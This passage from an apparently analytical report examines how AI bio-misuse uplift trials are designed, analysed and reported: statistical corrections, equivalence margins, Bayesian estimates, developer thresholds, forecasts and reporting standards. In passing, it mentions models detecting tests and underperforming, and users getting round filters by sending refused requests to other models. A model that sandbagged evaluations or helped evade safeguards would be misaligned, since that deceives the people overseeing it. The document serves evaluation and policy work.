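The scoring rule also made the results less precise. Anyone who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later ones. As Walsh notes, a person who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who got everything wrong.

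OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, but a non-significant result doesn't establish an upper limit on the effect.

### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI tested each measure separately for each task and each cohort. It did not state the number of tests, but five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 combinations. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold would be 92 percent.

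OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result is significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.001, rather than 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false positive across all the tests at or below 5 percent.

In a footnote, OpenAI said that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and had not corrected for multiple comparisons. It did not say whether this applied to the experts, the students or both.

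Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the Bonferroni correction had hidden a real warning in OpenAI's results. In his view, the correction is for researchers who test many unrelated ideas and report whichever one succeeds. He thought OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and should have tested it once. He suspected that OpenAI applied the correction out of inexperience rather than to hide the result, and he called for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test.

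Marcus is right that adding secondary measures to a study shouldn't make its main question harder to answer, but researchers have to name that question before they see the results. OpenAI listed five measures without naming a primary one. Total accuracy was a natural choice, but so was a combination of accuracy and completeness, and choosing between them afterwards would have been another way of searching for a significant result.

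His other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include more skilled experts, it would tend to lead on every task. He also noted that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, compared with 1 of 25 without it. A one-sided Fisher's test gives *p* = 0.17 for that comparison, and he could have chosen any of ten such comparisons.

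The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose AI raises scores by 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and each group has 25 people. A single one-sided test at the 5 percent threshold would detect the effect 80 percent of the time, but at the corrected threshold of 0.1 percent, it would do so only 27 percent of the time. Restoring the 80 percent detection rate would take two and a half times as many people.

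OpenAI acknowledged that missing a danger may be much worse than a false alarm, and that standard statistical methods are designed mainly to prevent false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude from this that researchers studying misuse should correct leniently for multiple comparisons and report both corrected and uncorrected *p*-values. Hong and colleagues made no correction for their secondary outcomes in the Active Site trial, reasoning that each measured a distinct laboratory skill. A Bonferroni correction for four outcomes would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and the *p*-value of 0.025 for cell culture among regular attenders would no longer have been significant.

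*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because the field is young, researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and early mistakes can set precedents. This is sensible advice for claiming that AI has an effect. In misuse research, however, a stricter threshold also produces more null results, which readers may take as reassurance.

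The two recommendations conflict only if a failure to prove danger counts as proof of safety. Researchers can demand strong evidence both before they report uplift and before they report its absence. Many results will then support neither conclusion. That is the right outcome when the data are weak, but someone still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

### Testing for the absence of an important effect

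A trial can show that the effect of AI is smaller than some limit, but not that it is exactly zero. Before they see the data, organisers have to set the largest uplift they would tolerate, known as the margin. They then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it.

Halsey illustrates this with the heart rates of deer during two activities. Suppose a difference of less than 10 beats per minute has no biological importance. An ordinary test gives *p* = 0.245, which doesn't show whether the heart rates differ. An equivalence test uses two further tests to check whether the data rule out a difference of 10 beats in either direction. Their *p*-values are 0.003 and 0.01, so the data rule out both, and any difference is too small to matter. If the second *p*-value were 0.437, the data would be inconclusive.

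A misuse exercise usually needs only the test for the upper limit, since a chatbot that makes attackers less successful is not a danger. For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, organisers can check whether the upper end of the 90 percent confidence interval is below the margin. If it is, they can rule out an intolerable uplift. The whole interval may still be above zero, in which case AI helps attackers, but by less than the margin.

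Suppose novices complete a task 6.6 percent of the time with or without AI, and organisers want to rule out a doubling. For a one-sided 5 percent test with 90 percent power (here, the chance of ruling out a doubling when AI truly has no effect), the number of people per group is approximately:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2(1 − *p*) / *p* ÷ (ln 2)²

The first term is 8.56. With *p* = 0.066, the second is 28.3. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and its square is 0.480:

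*n* = 8.56 × 28.3 / 0.480 ≈ 505 per group

The trial needs 1,010 people, more than six times as many as Active Site enrolled. Detecting a real doubling would take only about 700 people (350 per group), mainly because a trial in which AI has no effect produces fewer successes.

In a typical result, 33 people in each group would succeed, and the upper limit on the risk ratio would be about 1.5, well below 2. That margin is needed because chance will often put the AI group slightly ahead. If each group had 76 people and 5 successes, the upper limit would be about 2.7, so even a tie in a trial of that size can't rule out a doubling of the success rate.

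The required number depends heavily on the margin and the success rate:

| Increase to rule out | People per group if 6.6% succeed | People per group if 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1,475 | 417 |
| 2 times | 505 | 143 |
| 3 times | 201 | 57 |

It also depends on whether the margin is a ratio or a difference. Doubling 6.6 percent means adding 6.6 percentage points, but ruling out a gain of 6.6 points takes only about 243 people per group. If only 5 percent of the control group happen to succeed, doubling that rate adds 5 points, so the ratio sets a stricter limit. Organisers who choose between the two after seeing the data could pick whichever lets the AI system pass.

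A wide margin can make almost any result look reassuring. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for null results, with policy-relevant margins set in advance. But their example of the smallest effect of concern is a fivefold increase, which would mean tolerating a rise from 6.6 to almost 33 percent. Active Site's interval for the risk ratio excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling, so the trial is reassuring only if a doubling is considered tolerable.

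Researchers can avoid arguing about the margin by reporting the smallest one that the data exclude. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, uses this method. In the imaginary trial with 33 successes in each group, researchers would report that the data rule out an increase of more than about 1.5 times. Readers with different tolerances could then draw their own conclusions. Organisers still need to choose a margin in advance to decide how many people to recruit.

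OpenAI had no such margin in 2024. It treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern, but wrote that nobody yet knew how much additional access to information would be dangerous. Suppose it had decided that an average gain of 1 point was the most it could tolerate. The experts gained 0.88 points. With 25 people per group, the confidence interval would have extended above 1 unless everyone's scores were almost identical, so the study could not have ruled out an intolerable gain, with or without the Bonferroni correction.

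### What Bayesian estimates add

People usually want to know how likely it is that AI helps attackers. A *p*-value doesn't measure that probability, but a Bayesian analysis can estimate it if given a starting assumption about the effect, called the prior.

With little data, the probability that AI at least doubles the success rate depends heavily on the prior. The table shows approximate values of this probability, calculated from Active Site's primary outcome and from the imaginary trial with 33 successes in each group of 505.

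| Belief before the trial | After Active Site's result | After the imaginary trial |
|---|---|---|
| All ratios are equally plausible | 8% | 0.2% |
| AI probably has little effect (95% chance that the ratio is between 0.5 and 2) | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| AI probably helps a lot (95% chance that the ratio is between 1.1 and 4.5) | 35% | 1.3% |

The belief in the last row is centred on the 2.25-fold increase that experts and forecasters predicted for the Active Site trial. Someone who held it would have put the probability of at least a doubling at 63 percent before the trial and 35 percent afterwards. A sceptic's estimate would have fallen from 2.5 percent to about 1 percent. Both should have become less worried but would still disagree. After the larger trial they would nearly agree. Researchers who publish a Bayesian estimate should therefore repeat it with several reasonable priors, to show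 readers how much of the answer comes from the data.

Another approach, which requires no prior, is to compare how well two specific hypotheses explain the data. Active Site's primary result is about 2.6 times as likely if AI has no effect as it is if AI doubles the success rate. Halsey cites a convention under which a ratio of 8 is moderately strong evidence and 32 is strong, so a ratio of 2.6 is weak evidence against a doubling. For the imaginary trial, the ratio is about 70.

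A Bayes factor extends this comparison by averaging over a range of possible effects instead of picking one, so the result again depends on the prior. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* applies Bayes factors to 43 null results that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015. The evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied greatly between results, and larger trials generally provided stronger evidence. Results labelled "not significant" could therefore justify very different degrees of confidence.

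Researchers who use Bayesian methods still need a margin. They can claim that an important effect is absent only if the whole credible interval lies within the range they consider unimportant. For a typical task like those in the Active Site trial, the interval extended up to a ratio of 2.62, so the Bayesian analysis could not rule out a doubling either.

### Choosing an analysis after seeing the data

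When a trial has both a planned and a later analysis, people can quote whichever suits them. To reassure the public, a company could cite the risk ratio of 0.79 from the Active Site trial's planned analysis. To alarm the public, a campaigner could cite the later Bayesian estimate of 1.42.

Hong and colleagues limited this danger in several ways. They kept the planned test as the main result and labelled the Bayesian analysis as post hoc. They fitted four models, chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting, and reported that the others gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. They also published their code. The Bayesian analysis is still useful, but mainly for suggesting a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

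Analysts can also produce a null result by choosing a stricter correction, a two-sided test or a higher pass mark, any of which can make a significant difference non-significant. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose its correction for this reason, but without a plan published before the study, outsiders can't check. Romero-Severson and colleagues want researchers to combine numbers with observations of participants in a broader judgement about uplift. Observations can explain a null result, but a judgement with no fixed rules gives analysts even more room to choose the answer they prefer.

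### Wording for a null result

Walsh quotes RAND as concluding from its 2024 study that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The main comparison supported a weaker claim, that the plans' scores did not differ significantly. With only 12 plans to compare, the researchers could not rule out a moderate difference.

Here is how a report could describe the imaginary trial with 30 people per group: "Access to AI changed the success rate by an estimated 7 percentage points compared with internet access alone (95 percent confidence interval −10 to +24). The data are compatible with a large gain, no effect or a loss." The same principle applies to other kinds of null result:

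| What the researchers found | What a report may say | What it may not say |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference and a wide interval | "We found no statistically significant difference, and we cannot rule out a doubling." | "AI made no difference." |
| An interval that excludes the margin | "For these participants, tasks and models, we can rule out an uplift of 10 points or more." | "AI provides no uplift" or "the model is safe." |
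| Significance that disappears after correction | "The difference was significant before correction for 50 tests but not afterwards," with both *p*-values | Only whichever half suits the argument |
| A gain that is not significant | "The estimated gain was 0.9 points," with its interval | "At most a mild uplift," unless the interval's upper end is also mild |
| A Bayesian estimate designed after the results | "In a post hoc analysis with the stated prior, the probability that AI helped was 86 percent." | "The trial proved that AI probably helps." |

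## Using the result in a decision about risk

A trial measures how AI changes people's performance on a task, but developers and regulators have to judge how much harm a model could do. To estimate that harm from a trial's result, they need several numbers that no trial provides.

### From uplift to expected harm

For a given type of attack, the expected harm per year is the product of six quantities:

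- the number of people who try
- the share of them who obtain materials and a workspace
- the share of those who complete the task that the trial tested
- the share of those who complete the remaining stages
- the share of the resulting attacks that defences fail to stop
- the average harm of a successful attack

Suppose 20 people a year try to carry out an attack. Of these, 10 percent obtain the materials, 5 percent of those complete the laboratory work, and 20 percent of those complete the remaining stages. Defences stop half of the resulting attacks. That gives 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. Now suppose a trial shows that AI raises the success rate for the laboratory work from 5 to 25 percent, a fivefold uplift. In the table, each row after the second keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds one.

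| Assumption | Successful attacks per year | Multiple of the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.01 | 1 |
| Everyone uses AI, and nothing else changes | 0.05 | 5 |
| Only half of the attackers use AI | 0.03 | 3 |
| People who needed AI for the laboratory work are half as likely to complete the later stages | 0.02 | 2 |

The multiple shrinks further if the decision concerns all severe outbreaks. If laboratory accidents cause another 0.02 outbreaks a year with or without AI, the total rises from 0.03 to 0.04, an increase of a third.

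The risk can also grow more than fivefold. If AI makes an attack look feasible and 40 people try instead of 20, all of them with AI, the number of successful attacks rises tenfold. If AI also doubles the share who obtain materials, the number rises twentyfold. A trial that recruits its own participants and supplies the laboratory can't detect either effect.

Developers may know less about their own defences than they think. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure, in its August 2026 Risk Report, that the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. According to a news report on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere. Anyone who assumed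 during those months that the filters covered all traffic would have overestimated the defences.

### What forecasters made of the Active Site trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Active Site trial. Before the results were available, they predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. They also estimated what the result would mean for the risk of an outbreak.

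| Median prediction | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists were furthest from the truth, mainly because they overestimated what novices can do without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while superforecasters expected AI to double it. The differences between the groups are uncertain, since none of the institute's four significance tests gave a *p*-value below 0.05.

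The institute also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent. The forecasters then imagined repeating the trial with newer models and seeing 5 percent succeed with the internet alone and 25 percent with AI. Under that fivefold uplift, the median rose to 0.7 percent, a little more than double.

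The same figure results if a third of the original risk grows fivefold and the rest stays constant: 0.3 × (2/3 + 5/3) = 0.7. But the forecasters may not have reasoned this way. Some may have raised their estimates for several stages at once, because a large uplift would also be a sign that models had improved at other things.

An increase of 0.4 percentage points is a small change in probability, but it would add 400 expected deaths in that year if each such outbreak killed 100,000 people.

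### What the forecasts can validate

The trial showed that most forecasters had been too optimistic about novices and about AI. No comparable trial can check their outbreak forecasts. If 2028 passes without an outbreak, forecasts of 0.3 percent and 0.7 percent will have been almost equally accurate. The forecasters also disagreed far more about the starting level of risk than about the effect of uplift. The middle half of their original answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

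Predicting the trial accurately also does not prove that someone can predict outbreaks accurately. The 15 people who best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 percent, somewhat below the overall figure, but nobody can tell whether their estimate was closer to the truth.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the range of answers narrowed. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, so conformity may explain some of the narrowing.

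The institute concludes that the trial "appears to capture an important dimension of biorisk". The survey shows that forecasters believe this, but their belief isn't independent evidence that it's true. The survey is useful because it records, before the result is known, how much forecasters think a given result should change people's minds. Most forecasters expected only about 7 percent of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030, so a result of 25 percent would surprise them, and they have already said how they would interpret it.

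### Anthropic's uplift threshold in 2025

A developer that wants to act on a trial's result has to decide how much uplift is too much. Anthropic published thresholds in the May 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models. Its threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift on an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

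It compared the models with these limits in a trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

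Both ratios were below 2.8, but Anthropic rightly judged that, in such a small trial, Opus 4 was too close to that figure to rule out a dangerous level of uplift. The ratio would have been 2.8 for Opus 4 if the control group's true average had been 22.5 percent instead of 25, and for Sonnet 4 if it had been 15 percent. Both averages are within the 13 points either way that Anthropic reported. The trial alone was therefore weak evidence for clearing Sonnet 4 too, especially as participants used an early, probably less capable version. Anthropic also relied on Deloitte's red-teamers, who found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor.

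Although the trial could fail to clear a model, it could not have shown that a model had crossed the upper limit. Because the control group averaged 25 percent, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also listed an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points, it could not have been met either, since the largest possible gap was 75.

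These ratios also compare scores, not success rates. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a ratio of 2.53 does not mean that people with Opus 4 were two and a half times as likely to succeed. Anthropic called text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real attacks, which also depend on hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It still kept a similar threshold, to be conservative.

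### Why Anthropic acted without proof

Anthropic released Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters to stop the model from helping with weapons and stronger security against theft of the model. The company had determined that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls the decision to apply these protections precautionary.

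The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.8 that Anthropic had set as a sign of danger, and 0.72 on another. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 that would have caused concern. A laboratory pilot with eight participants in 2024 had found no uplift, but even the people without AI had done surprisingly well, so Anthropic had little reason to assume that a lack of hands-on skill would stop attackers.

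Acting on inconclusive evidence makes sense when one mistake would do much more harm than the other. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without filters would do 100 times as much harm as putting filters on a harmless one. Filters that work are then worth having once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1 percent. A developer in that position can justify adding filters without a statistically significant result, but needs strong evidence of safety to justify leaving them off.

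Filters do more harm to legitimate research as they cover more of biology, because someone developing a vaccine can ask the same question as someone developing a weapon, and a filter blocks both. If leaving a dangerous model unfiltered is 5 times as harmful as filtering a safe one, instead of 100 times, filters are worthwhile only when the probability of danger exceeds about 17 percent, and better evidence becomes much more valuable.

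### The thresholds that apply in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, defines two thresholds in words and sets no numerical limit on uplift in biology. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

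Anthropic says AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic doesn't commit to following this recommendation unconditionally, though it does commit to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections at both thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

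In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, which it called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Two months later, Anthropic's Risk Report rated the risk from both known and new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the new ones. These statements are compatible because a capability threshold describes what a model could contribute, while a risk rating also takes into account the number of attackers, the defences and the other stages.

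The drawback of flexible thresholds is that a developer under pressure to release a model can decide that a worrying result doesn't count. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic narrowed its higher threshold to cover only the replacement of scarce experts, although AI could help with new weapons in other ways. He expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but he wants them to honour it even then, because a commitment is meant to bind people who later find reasons to ignore it.

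The 2025 trial suggests that a precise number isn't enough either. Anthropic's limit of 2.8 was clear, but the measurement was too imprecise to show which side of it a model was on, so the decision still depended on judgement. A workable compromise is to keep the general threshold in words and state before each trial which results would lead to stronger safeguards.

### Trials and other kinds of evidence

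The argument for giving trials the most weight is that only they compare people using AI with similar people who don't have it. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence in four tiers, from lowest to highest: theoretical arguments, tests of the model alone, uplift studies in real laboratories, and actual incidents. Demonstrations don't get their own tier because SecureBio regards them mainly as a way to communicate other evidence.

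A trial's high rank among types of evidence doesn't help if the trial is poor. SecureBio considers Active Site's uplift study the only one so far that was large enough. Even a good trial may not persuade a regulator who worries about a different attacker from the one it studied. METR's post calls trials "first among equals" and recommends that policymakers look at the whole portfolio of evidence.

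Benchmarks are quick and cheap, and they can rule out some dangers, because a model that clearly lacks the necessary knowledge even with good elicitation is unlikely to help an attacker much. That argument is harder to use now that models beat experts on most biology benchmarks. Scores can also be too low, if a developer has an incentive to suppress them or the model detects the test and performs below its ability, or too high, if the answers were in its training data.

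Trials could make benchmarks more informative. If a trial's records show that bad advice about one step stopped many participants, evaluators can build a test of models' advice on that step and run it on every new model. SecureBio calls such tests "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. A higher score would suggest that fewer novices would get stuck at that step, but not that they would finish the task.

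Expert judgement is useful for the parts of the chain that nobody can safely test. But experts can all rely on the same assumption, and they may misjudge beginners, as the virologists' forecasts suggest. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success shows that the barrier can be overcome, but not how hard that is, and chemistry may be a poor guide to biology.

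Sources of evidence are most useful together when they have different weaknesses. Five benchmarks that all omit hands-on work give little more reassurance about laboratory skill than one does. A benchmark, a laboratory trial and a record of what users attempt share fewer weaknesses.

### What observed misuse adds

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The five biology cases all involved working scientists whose research could serve either medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm.

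Anthropic estimated uplift explicitly in one case. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on a dangerous virus. Filters on the stronger models confined the work to weaker models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker models provided limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design. In another case, a user had the more capable Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour.

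Neither case has a control group, so the estimate of limited uplift is a judgement rather than a measurement. SecureBio expects that AI's contribution to a real attack will also be hard to measure, because the first people to succeed with AI will probably be people who could almost have succeeded without it.

Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers seek out American models for sensitive work and evade restrictions to get them, but not as evidence of imminent biological threats. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

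This evidence is most useful for checking the threat model. The users in these cases had training, laboratories and institutional support, while the largest uplift trial tested novices, so a reassuring result from that trial is weak evidence about users like these. Observed use also shows how defences work in practice. One service sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so a filter at one company may only move a user to another company's model.

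This evidence misses what careful users hide, and it also lags behind the technology. The only misuse in the report that involved Anthropic's strongest models was one case of copying a model's abilities.

Observed use is more informative about cyberattacks, because they are frequent and victims can confirm the damage. In one intrusion, attackers using Claude went from a stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic concludes that AI has closed much of the gap between individuals and well-resourced groups. Cases like this show that criminals use AI in successful attacks, which no trial can do.

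### When the decision comes before the result

According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks to run and much longer to prepare. Developers therefore usually base their decisions on benchmarks, expert judgement and trials of older models. METR proposes running regular trials alongside the release schedule to check whether the faster tests are still reliable.

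Releasing first and testing later is defensible if the developer can correct a mistake. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten filters, limit access or withdraw the model. Suppose a model adds 0.01 successful attacks a year, as in the last row of the first table. If the developer discovers the danger in a trial after six months and removes it with new safeguards, the model will have added 0.005 expected attacks. If nobody can correct the mistake and the model stays useful to attackers for ten years, it will add 0.1, or 20 times as many.

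Even when a company runs the model on its own servers, a correction stops only future help, because users keep the answers they already have. The correction also depends on having safeguards ready. METR notes that recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a developer that starts building them only when a trial finds a danger will be late. METR adds that waiting for a trial is unacceptable if the possible harm in the meantime is too great.

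A developer can't correct a mistaken release of an open-weight model, because people can copy the model and run it where the developer can't monitor them. In a surveillance case from Anthropic's September report, for example, a consultant used Claude to design a platform for a state intelligence service, but the platform ran on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the design but didn't affect the finished platform.

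A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs worst-case evidence before release. That evidence should allow for the better tools that will appear while copies remain in circulation.

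## Reporting the exercise so that others can judge it

When a developer bases a decision on an exercise, outsiders usually have only a written report to judge whether the decision was sound. These reports can contain very little detail. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that model cards (another name for system cards) often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned an operation. Paskov and colleagues add that developers often omit key details for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with its 2025 trial. Hong and colleagues published far more about the Active Site trial, including the planned outcome, the counts for each task and their code, so outsiders can redo the calculations.

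### Details that are easy to leave out

Readers need to know every choice that could have changed the result. The threat model, participants, model version, safeguards, control group, time limit, tasks and scoring can usually be described in a sentence or two each. Researchers have more reason to leave out dropouts, changes of plan and conflicts of interest, because these can make a study look worse. As in the washing-machine trial, counting only the people who finished can hide uplift, so readers need to know how many started and finished in each group.

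A report should also state who paid for the study and who could edit, delay or block its publication. Suppose a developer commissions three trials of a model that helps attackers, and each trial independently has a 50 percent chance of detecting this. The chance that at least one trial finds no significant effect is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. A developer that can veto publication could then release only the reassuring results, even if the researchers ran all three trials honestly. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, but evaluators who depend on a developer for access or money may be unable to insist on such a contract.

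### Registering a plan when the task is secret

Pre-registration helps readers only if the report gives the plan's location and lists every departure from it. In misuse research, the plan may describe tasks that nobody should publish.

Organisers can split such a plan in two. The public part gives the number of participants, the groups, the main outcome (for example, "both graders judge the plan workable"), the largest tolerable uplift and the analysis. The confidential part describes the tasks, and organisers deposit it with an outside reviewer before the exercise starts.

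If the organisers have no reviewer yet, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the confidential part, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the code, and in practice nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. A reviewer who later receives the file can recalculate the code and confirm that the organisers haven't changed the file since publishing the code.

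Organisers could publish hashes of several plans and later reveal only the one that suits their results, so each hash should appear in a public registry under the name of a single study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points to registries that economists and psychologists already use.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Medicine has had a standard for reporting randomized trials since 1996. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has a checklist of 30 items and a diagram that tracks how many people entered, left and completed each group. New items cover data sharing, researchers' financial interests, missing data and what each group actually received. Recording what each group received is especially useful for AI, because a model can change halfway through a study. Researchers also have to report pass-or-fail results as both a difference and a ratio.

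Many journals endorse CONSORT, though it isn't law. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 items. This doesn't prove that CONSORT caused the difference, since careful researchers may prefer those journals. In any case, a developer that publishes results on its own website doesn't have to satisfy a journal editor.

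STREAM is voluntary too. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability and has 28 criteria, each worth one point if fully met and half a point if partly met. By STREAM's standard, a report must fully meet every criterion to give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests. The current version doesn't score uplift studies but offers provisional advice on them. For example, it says researchers should state how they defined a novice, what AI training participants received and how large an effect the study could detect.

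Neither standard covers everything a reader of a misuse exercise needs, but they complement each other well.

| What a reader needs | CONSORT 2025 | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Not requested | Type of attacker, route and ability tested |
| AI system | Enough detail to replicate its use, and what participants actually received | Exact version, active safeguards, prompting and tools |
| Example task | Not requested | At least one, with an answer, redacted if necessary |
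| Grading | How researchers measured outcomes and who was blinded | Graders' qualifications, procedure and agreement |
| Result that would cause concern | Not requested | The score, the reason for it and when evaluators set it |
| Changes of plan | All important changes, with reasons | Only whether evaluators registered certain judgements in advance |
| Dropouts | Numbers and reasons for each group | Not requested |
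| Money and influence | Funders, their role and researchers' interests | Not requested |
| Use in a decision | Not requested | Time available to interpret results, and notable disagreements |

Both standards concern the quality of the report, not of the study. A team could get a perfect score for fully describing a badly designed exercise, although readers could then see what was wrong with it.

A newer standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, covers independent assessments of AI. SecureBio has begun to check its own work against it, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). AEF-1 is voluntary, as is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the 2026 proposal for experiments on AI access.

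### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

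New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It doesn't bind developers until January 2027.

California's law doesn't require developers to report sample sizes, control groups or time limits, so a developer can comply and still publish a summary that nobody outside the company can check.

The EU's AI Act is also binding, and it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to document that testing. The code of practice that accompanies the Act is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each such model, normally by the time they release it. The code lists human uplift studies as one possible method of evaluation. It says that evaluations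 should have internal and external validity and that independent evaluators should take part, with some exceptions.

Signatories have to publish only a summary of this, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Officials in Brussels may therefore be able to judge an exercise that independent researchers can't.

### How fully developers report

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they were grading against their own standard, which did not exist when the companies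 published their reports.

The comparison used 23 criteria. For 16 of them, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly, and for eight of those, at least one report met it fully. No report met the other seven, even partly. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusions. The counts were lower for individual tests. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, even counting partial credit, and Google met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

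Small omissions changed what readers could conclude. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an easier format of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks one correct answer, and reported that both scored 59 percent, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio had both models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI named the format it used, but readers could not have known that this format might hide an improvement.

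Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is rough because some of the experts had taken a harder version of the test, but it still gives readers a much better idea of the risk than a comparison with earlier models does.

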